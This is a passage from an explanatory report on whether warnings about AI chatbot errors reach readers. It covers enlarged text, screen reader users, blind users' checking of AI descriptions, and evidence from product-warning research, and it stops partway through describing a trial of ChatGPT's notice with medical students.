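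Tang and colleagues, also in that review, compared magnifying the whole screen with magnifying only a movable patch, which leaves the rest of the page visible at normal size. Whole-screen magnification led to longer and more frequent pauses. With the patch, readers can see that there is something below the answer, even if they can't read it.

No published study appears to have measured how often readers catch errors in AI answers at enlarged text sizes. Research on low vision mostly measures reading speed, comfort and how people move around a page, so any effect on catching errors is an inference.

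It is uncertain whether enlarging the text increases or reduces the harm from errors in AI answers. Larger text can help people catch errors because they have to be able to read a date such as "November 4" before they can question it. Su and colleagues cite research in which people over 65 who used larger text managed mobile apps as well as young people did. Enlarging the text may be the best thing a reader with poor sight can do, even if it pushes a caveat off the screen.

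Enlarged text shows less at once, as a small screen does. Gallardo and colleagues cite a report by Nielsen that people understood complex content on small displays only about 48 percent as well as on desktop monitors, partly because they saw less of it at a time. They also cite Moran, who found that people understood short, simple texts about equally well on both, although they read longer or denser passages more slowly on phones. If the same holds for enlarged text, a wrong date in a short answer may be no harder to spot at 200 percent. A contradiction between the first and last lines of a long medical answer would probably be harder to spot, because the reader has to remember one line while scrolling to the other.

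## Answers heard through a screen reader

Someone reading at 300 percent text size sees a few lines at a time, but a screen reader user hears only one item at a time and has no cue at the edge of the screen that more follows.

Most respondents in WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) used AI. The survey ran in July and August and drew 1,780 people, most of them blind. Sixty percent commonly used AI to describe images, 41 percent to guide them through online tasks and 37 percent to summarise pages or documents. Eight percent reported none of the uses listed. Respondents volunteered, and more than half rated their screen reader skills as advanced, so these figures may overstate AI use among screen reader users in general. WebAIM didn't ask how often the AI was wrong or whether people checked its output.

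### How a chat sounds

A screen reader goes through a page's text, links, buttons and text boxes in the order they appear in the code, whatever the page looks like. Few people listen to a whole page, because they can jump to the next heading, link or button with a single key. To find something on a long page, 68 percent of respondents to WebAIM's survey go to the headings first, and 10 percent start by reading through the page. People who jump between headings skip a caveat in ordinary text unless it comes right after a heading where they stop.

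In a chat, new text appears while the user's cursor is elsewhere, usually in the text box. Developers can mark part of a page as a live region so that the screen reader speaks new text there without moving the cursor. The research chat in *Touching or Chatting* (2026), which a blind co-author helped test, uses live regions to announce "AI is thinking" and then read out each reply. Every message has its own heading, and the screen reader speaks "You said" or "Assistant said" before it.

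Commercial chatbots have been less consistent. *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) reports a test in which five accessibility experts, three of them blind, each wrote a question, read the reply and copied it in four products. The blind experts had over 20 years' experience with JAWS, which 55 percent of WebAIM's survey respondents use as their main desktop screen reader.

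| Product | While it writes the answer | When the answer is ready | Moving between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Announces that it is generating a response | Screen reader reads the answer | Headings such as "ChatGPT said" |
| Copilot | Silence | Screen reader reads the answer | Headings such as "Copilot said" |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded"; the user has to find the answer | Headings that contain the question |
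| Perplexity | Sometimes "Pending" | The user has to find the answer | No headings |

The experts found all four tools usable, but going back to hear an answer again took many steps in each one. Listeners need to do this when they want to question a date or a number. Perplexity also surrounded its answers with source links, which slowed navigation. The links help users who doubt an answer check it, but other users have to move past them.

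The experts didn't time anything, and beginners would probably struggle more than they did. The products may also have changed since. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026), a more recent study of complaints about AI tools for programmers, grouped 262 reports under screen readers and other assistive technology. Some users said that text arriving piece by piece made their screen reader freeze or skip lines. Like truncation, a skipped line can remove an exception from an answer, but there is no ellipsis to show that something is missing.

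### One answer, item by item

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about Election Day and gets two sentences: "Election Day is November 4, 2026 [1]. Polls are open from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. [2]." The chatbot has coloured the first sentence amber because its source doesn't support the date, and the second green. Below the answer are a copy button, the text box and, last, the notice "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." If the chat reads out replies as ChatGPT did in the tests, the voter hears roughly this:

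| On the screen | As the answer arrives | If she goes back and reads item by item |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in amber | The sentence, without the colour | The same |
| Source number | "One", run into the sentence, or nothing | "Link, one" |
| Copy button | Nothing | "Copy, button" |
| Notice below the text box | Nothing | The notice, if she goes on past the text box |

Screen readers can report the colour of text, but they normally don't, and "amber" would mean little to a listener who hadn't heard what the colours stood for. The source number is read out as a link, but "one" doesn't tell her whose page it opens, as a link labelled "state election office" would.

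Her screen reader can read the notice aloud, but when the answer arrives, her cursor is in the text box. To hear the answer again, she moves up the page, away from the notice. If she jumps to the answer's heading and reads down, she reaches the text box before the notice and has no reason to continue. A sighted reader may see the notice by accident, but she has to look for it. She might explore the whole page on her first visit, but after that n, the chance of noticing the caveat, may be close to zero for her.

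Moving the notice to the end of the spoken answer would help only people who listen that far. Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, describe 200 words a minute as close to the default speed of commercial speech software. At that speed, a 160-word answer takes 48 seconds, and the listener can silence it with one key as soon as she hears the date. A ten-word caveat at the start would take three seconds, but hearing it before every answer would soon become tiresome.

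### What WCAG requires of colour, structure and announcements

WCAG 2.2, the current version, is now also the international standard ISO/IEC 40500:2025 (Amado-Salvatierra, 2026, *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials*). Most institutional policies require Level AA, which includes all Level A requirements.

Criterion 1.4.1 (Level A) forbids using colour as the only visual means of conveying information, so the amber sentence fails it. Underlining the sentence as well would solve the problem for a colour-blind reader, but a screen reader normally doesn't announce underlining either. Criterion 1.3.1 (Level A) covers that case by requiring that any information or structure a page conveys through its appearance also be available to software or be stated in the text. The word "unsupported" beside the date would meet both criteria. Criterion 1.3.1 also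 requires a line that looks like a heading to be a heading in the code, so that people can jump to it.

Criterion 4.1.3 (Level AA) requires that a screen reader be able to announce status messages without moving the user's cursor. These are short messages about the result of an action, a wait, the progress of a task or an error, such as "Gemini is typing". Under W3C's guidance on search pages, a message about the number of results is a status message, but the list of results is not. By that reasoning, a chat can meet the criterion by announcing that an answer has arrived, even though the user still has to find it.

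None of these rules requires a chatbot to make screen readers announce its permanent notice. A notice that has been on the page from the start doesn't report a change, so it isn't a status message, and it may come last in the code as long as the order still makes sense. The text-size criteria have the same gap.

Automatic checkers don't show how hard a page is to use. In tests by Leporini and colleagues, Google's checker, Lighthouse, scored all four chatbots above 90 percent, although such tools often gave wrong results on these complicated pages. Another checker, WAVE, found unlabelled form controls in every product except Gemini.

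Software companies describe their own compliance in accessibility conformance reports, using a standard form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template. For each WCAG criterion, the company gives an answer such as "supports" or "partially supports". Microsoft and Google publish these reports for many of their products. A report shows buyers whether the company thinks its status messages meet criterion 4.1.3, but the form doesn't cover whether a user hears a caveat before acting on an answer.

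The text that a model writes also needs proper structure. When Amado-Salvatierra asked a general-purpose model for teaching materials, the average compliance score was 24 percent with an ordinary request and 97 percent when the request spelled out the WCAG rules. He produced only one item of each type per request and was the only scorer, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large.

### Errors in descriptions of images

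A blind person often asks an AI about a picture because she can't see it, so she can't compare the answer with the picture. This means that k, the share of checks that find the error in the harm formula, is low no matter how willing she is to check.

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) describes a study in which twelve blind and low-vision people photographed 15 groceries at home with an app that spoke a name for each one. They judged whether the name was right and said how sure they were, then went through all 15 again in a different order. The app was right in 76 percent of trials, and participants caught an average of 49 percent of its errors.

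Participants rejected fewer than one in 25 of the correct names, but they believed wrong names almost as firmly as right ones. They were certain or very certain in 84 percent of the trials in which they accepted an error, compared with 90 percent when they accepted a correct name. They decided faster in the second round but were no better at catching errors. They caught 46 percent, compared with 51 percent in the first round, which is not a significant difference. Eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

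Touch explains some of the successes. Diced tomatoes and chicken broth feel different when the can moves, but Coca-Cola and Diet Coke don't. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app named the same flavour for two cans of sparkling water. The app used an older kind of image recognition that produces a single name, and Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to find in the long descriptions that newer models write. The participants also knew they were there to judge the app, so people using one to make dinner would probably catch fewer errors.

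People may believe an error even after hearing a spoken warning. In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017), six blind or visually impaired people went through tweets with automatic captions. One tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people, and the picture showed two statues of David. The caption, which began "I'm not really confident", described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant heard the caveat but still used the mistaken caption to make sense of the tweet, concluding that the tennis player might be gay.

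People have since learned more about what AI gets wrong. For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen reader users, who treated all information as provisional, whether it came from AI or from a sighted helper. Tang and colleagues think that distrust of AI is now more common among blind people than overtrust. The 26 people Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* said they check AI by trying an app on things they already know, using touch and other senses, asking a sighted person or running a second app. The two apps sometimes contradict each other, and the user then can't tell from their answers which one is wrong.

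Doubting an AI answer helps little if the user can't check it well. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, watched 12 blind people use an AI tool of their choice for about two hours each to analyse inflation data or edit a marksheet in a spreadsheet. Every participant checked the AI's work. The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them in visual tasks, such as a missing chart or the wrong colour in a cell, and participants missed about half of the visual errors. So c, the share who check, was close to 1 and k was about a half for visual errors, and a caveat telling these people to check would have added almost nothing.

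Nine of the 12 participants checked answers with a second AI model, which sometimes gave them false confidence because different models can make the same mistake. Participants also tended to trust a tool more if it worked well with their screen reader or had a good reputation. A company that fixes its headings and labels may therefore raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. The labels are still worth fixing, but fixing them doesn't make it easier for users to question an answer.

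### Errors in text

A blind reader can check a written claim against a written source as well as a sighted reader can, but it takes longer. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), an interview study of 14 blind people, participants described checking AI instructions by carrying out each step, listening to the screen reader's response and retracing their steps to make sure nothing had broken. Work that takes a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. One participant followed wrong steps for a JAWS setting two or three times, thinking the mistake was their own.

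Suppose a sighted reader needs 20 seconds to check a date and a screen reader user needs two minutes. At the earlier estimate of nine checks for each error found, the sighted reader spends three minutes to find an error and the screen reader user spends 18. The times are guesses, but any such difference gives the screen reader user more reason to stop checking, which lowers c.

Some errors also harm blind users more. Following bad advice about screen reader settings can disable the tool a person needs to notice the problem and undo it. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied blind people assembling and operating household products. They found that AI help was often incomplete or misleading, which added to the problems caused by inadequate manuals.

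*I look at it as the king of knowledge*, another interview study, found that whether blind people check an answer depends on the context, the stakes, whether they can verify the information and whether the answer sounds believable. A plausible error can therefore go unchecked. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), the AI gave no sign of doubt when it made a measurement error, and one interviewee caught it only because they knew the subject.

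People seem to check an AI tool's reading of text less than its descriptions of pictures. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a participant trusted what the AI read from a package because "the app would not invent information". But for medication labels and medical reports, participants preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several tools.

Source references don't fully solve the problem. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about science documents and lets users open the record behind each answer. The paper leaves open whether a blind reader can practically check an answer by opening that record or going back to the original PDF. The doubt about PDFs is reasonable, since 86 percent of WebAIM's respondents thought a PDF was likely to give them significant accessibility problems.

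### Making uncertainty audible

A chatbot that can't use amber to signal doubt can express it in words. In a second study by MacLeod and colleagues, 100 people with visual impairments read ten captions online, with the computer's confidence phrased in one of four ways. Some heard "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", others heard "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat", and the rest got similar statements without numbers. Wording that stressed the chance of error made people more likely to blame a mismatch on the caption instead of on missing details, but overall trust in the captions was about the same for all four wordings.

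Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed would have used confidence ratings to discard poor results quickly, while others thought that listening to them would interrupt their work. The grocery app in Hong and Kacorri's experiment simply answered "Don't know" when its confidence was low. Participants then usually turned the object to show another side and tried again. About a quarter of the names the app was confident enough to give were still wrong.

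The voice itself can signal doubt. Nowrin and Vertanen asked 48 sighted people to dictate sentences, listen to the computer's transcription, and say whether it contained a mistake.

| How the computer spoke | Correct judgments | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow (140 words a minute) | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
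| Beep first when unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Only the difference between 85 and 76 percent was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that selective slowing beats normal speech. Across all four versions, people could point to only 49 percent of the individual mistakes and 2 percent of the words the computer had added. They knew the right version because they had spoken the sentences themselves, whereas someone listening to an AI answer doesn't know what it should say. Experience with synthetic speech may not help much. In Nowrin and Vertanen's *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, 12 blind and 12 sighted people listened for errors in their own dictation. The blind participants found 42 percent of the errors and the sighted participants found 38 percent, which was not a significant difference.

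Another method lets people hear where several answers disagree. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested it with 15 blind and low-vision people, who had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. They got one AI description for some images and nine for others. The nine, three from each of three models, came either as a list or merged into one text with a summary of agreements and disagreements. One summary showed that Claude had described the main piece of furniture as a bed and Gemini had described it as an armchair or couch.

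| What participants got | Unreliable claims reported per image | False statements correctly spotted, in total | False alarms, in total | Reliability rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 7 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 42 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Nine merged, with summary | 2.62 | 63 | 13 | 3.93 |

The increase from 7 to 63 correct reports isn't a ninefold rise in the share of errors caught, because nine descriptions contain more false statements than one. The researchers counted the errors people found but not how many there were to find. Participants also knew they were looking for errors, and the images were deliberately difficult.

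Still, people with a single description had very little basis for judging its reliability. Their most common reason for calling something unreliable was a lack of detail, which isn't evidence that a statement is false. One participant thought a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although descriptions of that chart had some of the most factual errors. With nine descriptions, almost everyone relied on disagreements between them. This caused some false alarms, as when a participant doubted a correct detail about Romania because only some models had mentioned it.

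Eleven of the 15 liked the summary best. Most found the full list too long to remember, a particular problem in speech because the listener can't glance back. Touch can help. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites an experiment in which blind people became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image in layers by touch instead of reading a caption. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) describes a map that speaks and vibrates, so a reader can check a spoken claim about a place on the surface where she heard it.

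Comparing answers could work for text too, and would probably have exposed the "November 4" error, since other chatbots gave the right date. It would have failed on the Arizona signature deadline in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, because a summary would have reported five models agreeing and Gemini, the only one that was right, as the exception.

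## Warnings on products and medicines

In most of the experiments on spoken answers, people knew they were listening for mistakes, but researchers who study product warnings often hide their purpose. They give someone a hazardous task, put a warning on the label or in the instructions, and watch whether the person takes the precaution, such as putting on gloves. Because these experiments measure behaviour, they are a useful guide to c, the share of people who notice a caveat and then act on it.

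### Where the warning goes

In 1987 Michael Wogalter and five colleagues gave people written instructions for a chemistry task, with a safety warning either before or after the steps. In their 2002 review, Wogalter and colleagues list the experiment among those that support putting the warning first. Someone who follows instructions line by line has handled the chemicals before reaching a warning at the end.

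J. Paul Frantz, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, put the warning inside the directions. *Product warning labels*, an article by Pobojewski in the university's newspaper, describes his experiments. Frantz told 80 students that he was studying how background music affects household tasks. A hidden camera filmed them as they unclogged a sink with drain cleaner and applied wood sealant to a plant stand. Each product had four versions of its label, one modelled on the store label and three reworded.

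When a safety instruction was in a separate warning section, 48 percent of the students read it, compared with 82 percent when it was in the directions. More than twice as many students complied with an explicit precaution ("open a window") as with a vague one ("use in a well-ventilated area"). Explicit precautions inside the directions produced six times the compliance of the original label. However, Pobojewski doesn't give the underlying rates, and if Frantz divided the students evenly, only about 20 used each version of a label, so the increase could be from 3 people to 18.

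Frantz found that the students scanned the label for the part that would help them finish the job and skipped the rest. A coloured box may make skipping easier, because it marks the text that isn't directions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date also has a goal, and can easily skip a notice set apart from the answer.

A master's thesis, *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, partly contradicts this. It tested product labels with the warning at the top, middle or bottom, with or without highlighting, and with either the critical sentence or a superfluous one first. Another label had no warning section and gave the critical information in the directions. Participants then used the product. More people noticed the warning than read it, and more read it than followed it. Position and highlighting did not affect compliance, but starting with the superfluous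 sentence reduced it, because people stopped reading before they reached the critical one. Even with the most effective label, fewer than half of users complied.

Google's health disclaimer had the same fault, because its sentence about AI mistakes came last.

The thesis also found that people who read the critical information in the directions were much more likely to forget it when they needed it than people who read it under a warning heading. Together with Frantz's result, this suggests that more people read a precaution when it is in the directions, but those who read it under its own heading remember it better. Remembering matters for AI answers because people often act on them later. For example, a voter may read an election date a week before voting.

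Wogalter and colleagues call the research on placement within instructions equivocal, and practice varies too. On the US Drug Facts panel, the standard label for nonprescription medicines, the warnings have their own heading and come before the directions. The 1987 experiment supports that order, and the thesis suggests that the heading helps memory, but Frantz's students might well have skipped the warnings on such a label and gone straight to the directions.

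There is more agreement that a warning should be close to the hazard. *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010) cites an experiment in which more people complied with a warning on the product itself than with one on the box or in the manual. The warning on the product was also the only one that alerted the more expert users. Wogalter and colleagues report that 98 percent of participants in another experiment noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with. In a chat, the closest equivalent of the filing cabinet is the sentence that contains the date. A company's help page is more like the manual, and a notice below the text box is somewhere in between.

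People are also more likely to follow a warning that they have to move before using the product. A chatbot could imitate this with a message that the reader has to dismiss before copying an answer. At an error rate of 14 percent, though, about six in seven of these interruptions would be for correct answers.

### What the pooled results show

Compliance with warnings varies widely between experiments, so researchers have pooled the results. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration guide, describes a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 79 experimental conditions. Warnings made both students and non-students behave more safely, although a few backfired.

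In 2004 Argo and Main pooled more than 44 studies to find out what makes a warning work better at each stage. According to Andrews, vivid design and a place on the product itself drew more attention, but nothing they examined improved comprehension. People who knew a product well paid less attention to its warning and yet complied more. (Andrews also lists higher costs of complying among the things that increased compliance. That would be surprising, and it may be a slip.)

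*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a larger meta-analysis of 243 effects from 66 articles. It separates labels meant to make people cut down or stop using a product, such as those on cigarettes, from labels meant to make people use a product safely, such as those on drain cleaner. The figures are correlations, where 0 means the label had no effect.

| Outcome | Labels for cutting down or stopping | Labels for safe use |
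|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Suppose that half of a group sees a label and that half of the whole group behaves as the label asks. A correlation of 0.18 then means that 59 percent of those who saw the label behaved that way, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't. At 0.39, the figures are about 70 and 30 percent.

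For labels that ask people to stop, the effect on behaviour is little more than half the effect on attention. The warning-processing model predicts this decline because some people drop out at every stage. Safe-use labels follow the pattern only as far as judgment, and their effect on behaviour is the largest of all. This may be because people can put on gloves when a label tells them to without coming to think of the product as more dangerous, or because experimenters often leave the gloves within reach. The table's rows also combine different studies with different participants, so they don't follow one group of people from noticing to acting.

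A caveat on an AI answer is closer to a safe-use label, since the company wants people to keep using the product. That is mildly encouraging. If the first explanation is right, a caveat requesting one easy action would work better than one meant to make readers more suspicious of AI. If the second is right, the effect depends on whether readers have a way to check the answer within reach, as the gloves were, and a notice with no link beside it doesn't provide one.

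Labels also worked better when other communication had prepared people for them, with a correlation of 0.49. None of these studies concerned AI, but news reports about chatbots giving wrong voting dates might similarly prepare readers for a caveat.

### Size, wording and pictures

The advice to make warnings large and easy to see is well supported, at least for attention and memory. Andrews cites research in which people remembered disclosures better in 11-point than in 8-point type, and better on a white background than on a dark one. People also noticed alcohol warnings more when they covered a larger area, had fewer characters per inch and stood apart from other text. Google's health disclaimer goes against this advice by using smaller, lighter type.

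Evidence on other features is mixed. Wogalter and colleagues cite a study in which passers-by looked more often at signs with thick, colourful borders. Sattler, Lippy and Jordan (1997) report in *Hazard Communication*, a review for the US workplace safety regulator, that pictures and colour made people respond faster but a border did not. In the studies that Wogalter and colleagues review, people found a bulleted list of the symptoms of toxic shock syndrome quicker to search than a paragraph. Frantz's numbered directions had no significant effect on how well his labels worked.

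Much warning label design in the United States follows ANSI Z535, a voluntary standard from the American National Standards Institute that assigns a signal word to each level of danger. According to the definitions Smith quotes, WARNING is for hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone, and CAUTION is for those that may cause minor or moderate injury. Wogalter and colleagues report that people reliably take DANGER to be the strongest word and NOTICE the weakest, but don't clearly distinguish WARNING from CAUTION. So readers may miss the difference between a risk of death and a risk of minor injury.

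Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning have four parts: a signal word, the hazard, its consequences and what to do about it. The notice "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." includes a hazard and a rather vague instruction, but no signal word or consequence. Whether the missing parts matter is less clear than the guidelines suggest. Sattler and colleagues point out that the four-part rule rests mainly on studies of which labels people prefer, and that a warning may work without all four parts. *Why Warnings Fail* (2004), an article in the trade magazine *Occupational Health & Safety*, argues that there is little real-world evidence for following a standard format at all, and attributes failures to the limits of human attention and people's ability to adapt.

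The evidence for specific wording is stronger because it includes behaviour. It comes from Frantz's result about opening a window and from an experiment by Smith in which people installed computer memory, a job in which static electricity can damage the parts. They complied more with an explicit warning on the product than with a general one. Andrews reports that people understand specific information better than general advice such as "consult your doctor", and disclosures of ten words or fewer better than long ones. A caveat can be both specific and short. "Confirm this date with your state election office" has eight words and tells the voter what to check and where. However, the software has to recognise that the answer contains a voting date.

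Researchers have studied pictures more thoroughly than any other warning feature, because many countries put them on cigarette packs. *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 experiments that compared pictures with text alone. According to tobaccolabels.ca's *Health Warning Labels Research*, pictures attracted and held attention better, produced stronger thoughts and emotions, and did more to increase people's intention to quit. A later meta-analysis of 57 studies with 42,854 participants confirmed this. Intending to quit is much easier than quitting, but the website also cites a review by Hammond (2011), which found that Canada's 2001 warnings led to more attempts to quit.

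It is hard to see what picture could warn readers that an AI answer may be wrong. A photograph of a diseased lung shows the harm itself, but "this may be wrong" is an abstract idea, and Wogalter and colleagues note that pictures convey abstract ideas less well than simple, concrete ones. The international standard requires 67 percent of the public to understand a symbol when tested, and the American standard requires 85 percent. Such a test would have been useful for the small icon on Apple's first notification summaries.

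Sattler and colleagues report that telling people once what a symbol means can greatly improve their understanding. They also found that people generally understood Canada's official symbols for fire and poison but had trouble working out which precautions a particular product needed. Similarly, readers could know that an AI icon stands for possible errors and still not know which sentence to check.

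Small packages, like small screens, have little room for warnings. Wogalter and Young (1994), in *The effect of alternative product-label design on warning compliance*, suggest that attaching a tag to a product with little surface for a label can improve compliance. The added space on a tag is visible, whereas text behind a "Show more" button stays hidden until someone presses it.

### What repetition does

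People who know a product well are less likely to read its warning. Smith reviews several studies of this. In one, 35 people rated 12 products, and the correlation between familiarity and the likelihood of reading the warning was −0.66. In a study of swimming pools, the people who had owned a pool longest were the least likely to notice a warning sign beside one. Women who had used tampons before were less likely to notice the warning about toxic shock syndrome than women who hadn't.

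The effect of familiarity depends on how dangerous the product seems. In a 1983 study that Smith describes, the correlation between familiarity and looking for a warning was −0.50 for products with slight hazards, such as washing-up liquid, but was not significant for pesticides and turpentine. Another study found that perceived hazard mattered more than familiarity to people's willingness to read a warning. If most people see AI answers as only slightly hazardous, regular users will soon stop looking at the notice.

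Most of these studies compare people with more and less experience, so they can't separate habituation from knowledge. An experienced user may skip the label because she knows what is on it. For example, someone who has used drain cleaner for years can ignore the label and still put on gloves. Argo and Main found that familiar users comply more, which suggests that this is often the case.

With repeated exposure, people can come to believe a warning less, as well as notice it less. Andrews notes that frequent drinkers are likely to know about the warnings on alcohol but find them less believable than occasional drinkers and non-drinkers do. Frequent drinkers see the warnings most, but they also have the most reason to reject them.

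Repeated exposure is easier to study on computers, where software can show the same warning many times and record each response. In a field experiment published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues had people install apps on their phones over three weeks, and some of the apps triggered a warning about risky permissions. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller for people whose warnings looked different each time.

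Cigarette warnings have the same problem over a longer period. Hammond's review found that they become less effective unless authorities rotate them. In the 2017 meta-analysis, the correlation for frequency of exposure was 0.12, so showing people a label more often made only a small difference to how well it worked.

Changing a warning's design restores attention, but that may not help much if the message isn't useful. If an AI company changed the colour and position of its notice every day, readers would probably notice it more often, but they would have no more reason to check the answer.

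Smith's computer experiment still gives a reason to keep repeating a warning. Participants who had more time with the product manual, which contained the safety instruction, complied more. A label on the product increased compliance further, however much time people had with the manual. Smith's explanation is that a warning can remind people of what they already know when they need it. A voter who has read about chatbots inventing dates may not think of it while planning her week, and a caveat beside the date could remind her. A caveat at the bottom of the screen seems less likely to do so, because it is further from the date.

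### A constant hazard and an occasional error

Drain cleaner is always caustic, so the warning on the bottle is true each time someone opens it. A standing notice that AI answers may be wrong is also always true, but the answer above it is usually right. Andrews lists false alarms and the absence of immediate harm among the conditions under which people become desensitised to a warning. Both apply here, since most answers are correct and a voter given the wrong date may not find out until she reaches the polling place.

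She therefore rarely has the experience that would correct her. At an error rate of 14 percent, about one answer in seven is wrong. If she later learns of one in five of those errors, she learns of one for every 36 answers she gets. If the model improves and only 5 percent of answers are wrong, she learns of one for every 100.

Ignoring a warning usually does no harm, whether it is on a product or an AI answer. Most people who skip the gloves a label recommends don't get burned that time. The two warnings differ mainly in the precaution they call for. Gloves take a few seconds to put on, work every time, and protect the hands without the user having to know when a splash is coming, so the user can make wearing them a habit and forget the label. Checking an AI answer takes new work each time, often much of the work the reader hoped to avoid, and may still miss an error.

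The harm formula implies that a one-minute check is worth making only if acting on the error would waste more than about nine minutes, given the earlier estimate of nine checks for each error found. At an error rate of 5 percent, the threshold is 25 minutes.

By this measure, it is sensible for readers to ignore the notice under an answer about a film's release date, but the warfarin patient who asks about ibuprofen should check the answer even if errors are very rare. A standing notice has the same wording and prominence in both cases, so readers who learn to ignore it on film questions may also ignore it on medical ones.

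Pesticides and washing-up liquid come in different bottles with different labels, so product makers don't face this problem in the same form. In the studies that Smith reviews, people looked more carefully for a warning when a product seemed more dangerous. A chatbot answers all kinds of questions in the same window and the same confident style, so its users have much less to help them judge the danger. Chatbots could follow the example of products by varying the caveat with the harm an error could do, but this could cause more false alarms on medical answers.

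Experienced users' knowledge is also less useful with AI. Someone who has stopped reading the drain cleaner label still knows that the liquid burns, which is all she needs to know. A longtime chatbot user knows that it makes mistakes, but not whether a date it gives her today is wrong.

Some experiments have tested warnings about false statements, which are closer to the AI case than warnings about chemicals. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* examines why people go on relying on information after it has been retracted. A specific warning that explained this effect in detail made participants rely less on the outdated information. A general reminder that people don't always check facts before publishing them, which resembles "AI can make mistakes", did less. The specific warning worked better still when participants also got a plausible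 alternative to the retracted explanation, but some of them continued to use the false information. Unlike readers of an AI answer, the participants had been told which statement was wrong.

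## The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes

Most chatbots also rely on a general reminder. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *AI Disclaimers* (mvark, 2024), a blog post, recorded the notices of several rivals in June 2024. Claude's was "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." Gemini's specifically mentioned errors in information about people. Pi's asked users not to rely on its information, and Perplexity had no notice.

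OpenAI used to give new users more detail about possible errors. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes a home page that told them ChatGPT might get things wrong. One of the paper's authors never saw it in several months of use, and saw only a line of small type under each conversation warning that ChatGPT could be wrong about people, places or facts. The later wording leaves out these kinds of error and adds an instruction to check. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025), a comparison of chatbot interfaces, describes an earlier ChatGPT page with a prominent "Limitations" column about errors, bias and gaps in knowledge. Disclaimers had since become much less visible. In all the interfaces it compared, they were in smaller, paler type than the descriptions of the chatbot's abilities, and nearer the edge of the screen.

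The *AI patterns library*, a collection of interface designs from the software company TechMagic, shows three main positions for the notice. The last two columns follow from the order of items on the page.

| Position | Example | During a long answer | With a screen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the text box | Microsoft Copilot | Stays on the screen | Comes after the text box |
| Below the answer, near the copy button | Claude, Notion AI | Off the screen until the reader reaches the end | Comes straight after the answer |
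| Top of the conversation | Booking.com | Scrolls away after one or two answers | Comes before the first answer |

TechMagic expects users to notice the second kind when they copy an answer, but reports no test results. That position would help the voter with the screen reader, because they would reach the notice before the text box.

On a phone, the on-screen keyboard covers the space where a notice below the text box would be. An app can move the notice up with the text box or leave it hidden. No published comparison of what the main apps do seems to exist. A hidden notice matters most when someone looks back at an answer while typing a follow-up question, because otherwise they can close the keyboard to read.

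### Whether readers notice it

No published eye-tracking study seems to have measured how often people look at these notices. The nearest evidence comes from *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which recorded people's gaze and mouse movements as they read chatbot answers. On average, they paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. When two answers appeared side by side, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one and the top middle of the left-hand one. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them, so a notice is probably more likely to be seen below a short answer than below a long one.

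An experiment with advertising gives a rough figure for n, the chance that a reader notices the caveat. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot worked advertisements into its replies and showed a small disclosure modelled on Google's label for sponsored results. Of the 60 people who had the disclosure on their screens, 27 noticed it without clicking, four clicked on it, and 29 did not notice it. If half of readers notice a standing caveat, the earlier guesses for c and k give 17 errors caught out of 140.

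Half is probably too high for regular chatbot users. The advertising label was new to participants, and some were already suspicious of the product recommendations in the replies. A notice that someone has seen under hundreds of answers has neither advantage.

### A trial with medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own wording of the notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. They then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen, and could change their answer. A randomly selected group saw the notice prominently displayed, and the others didn't see it.

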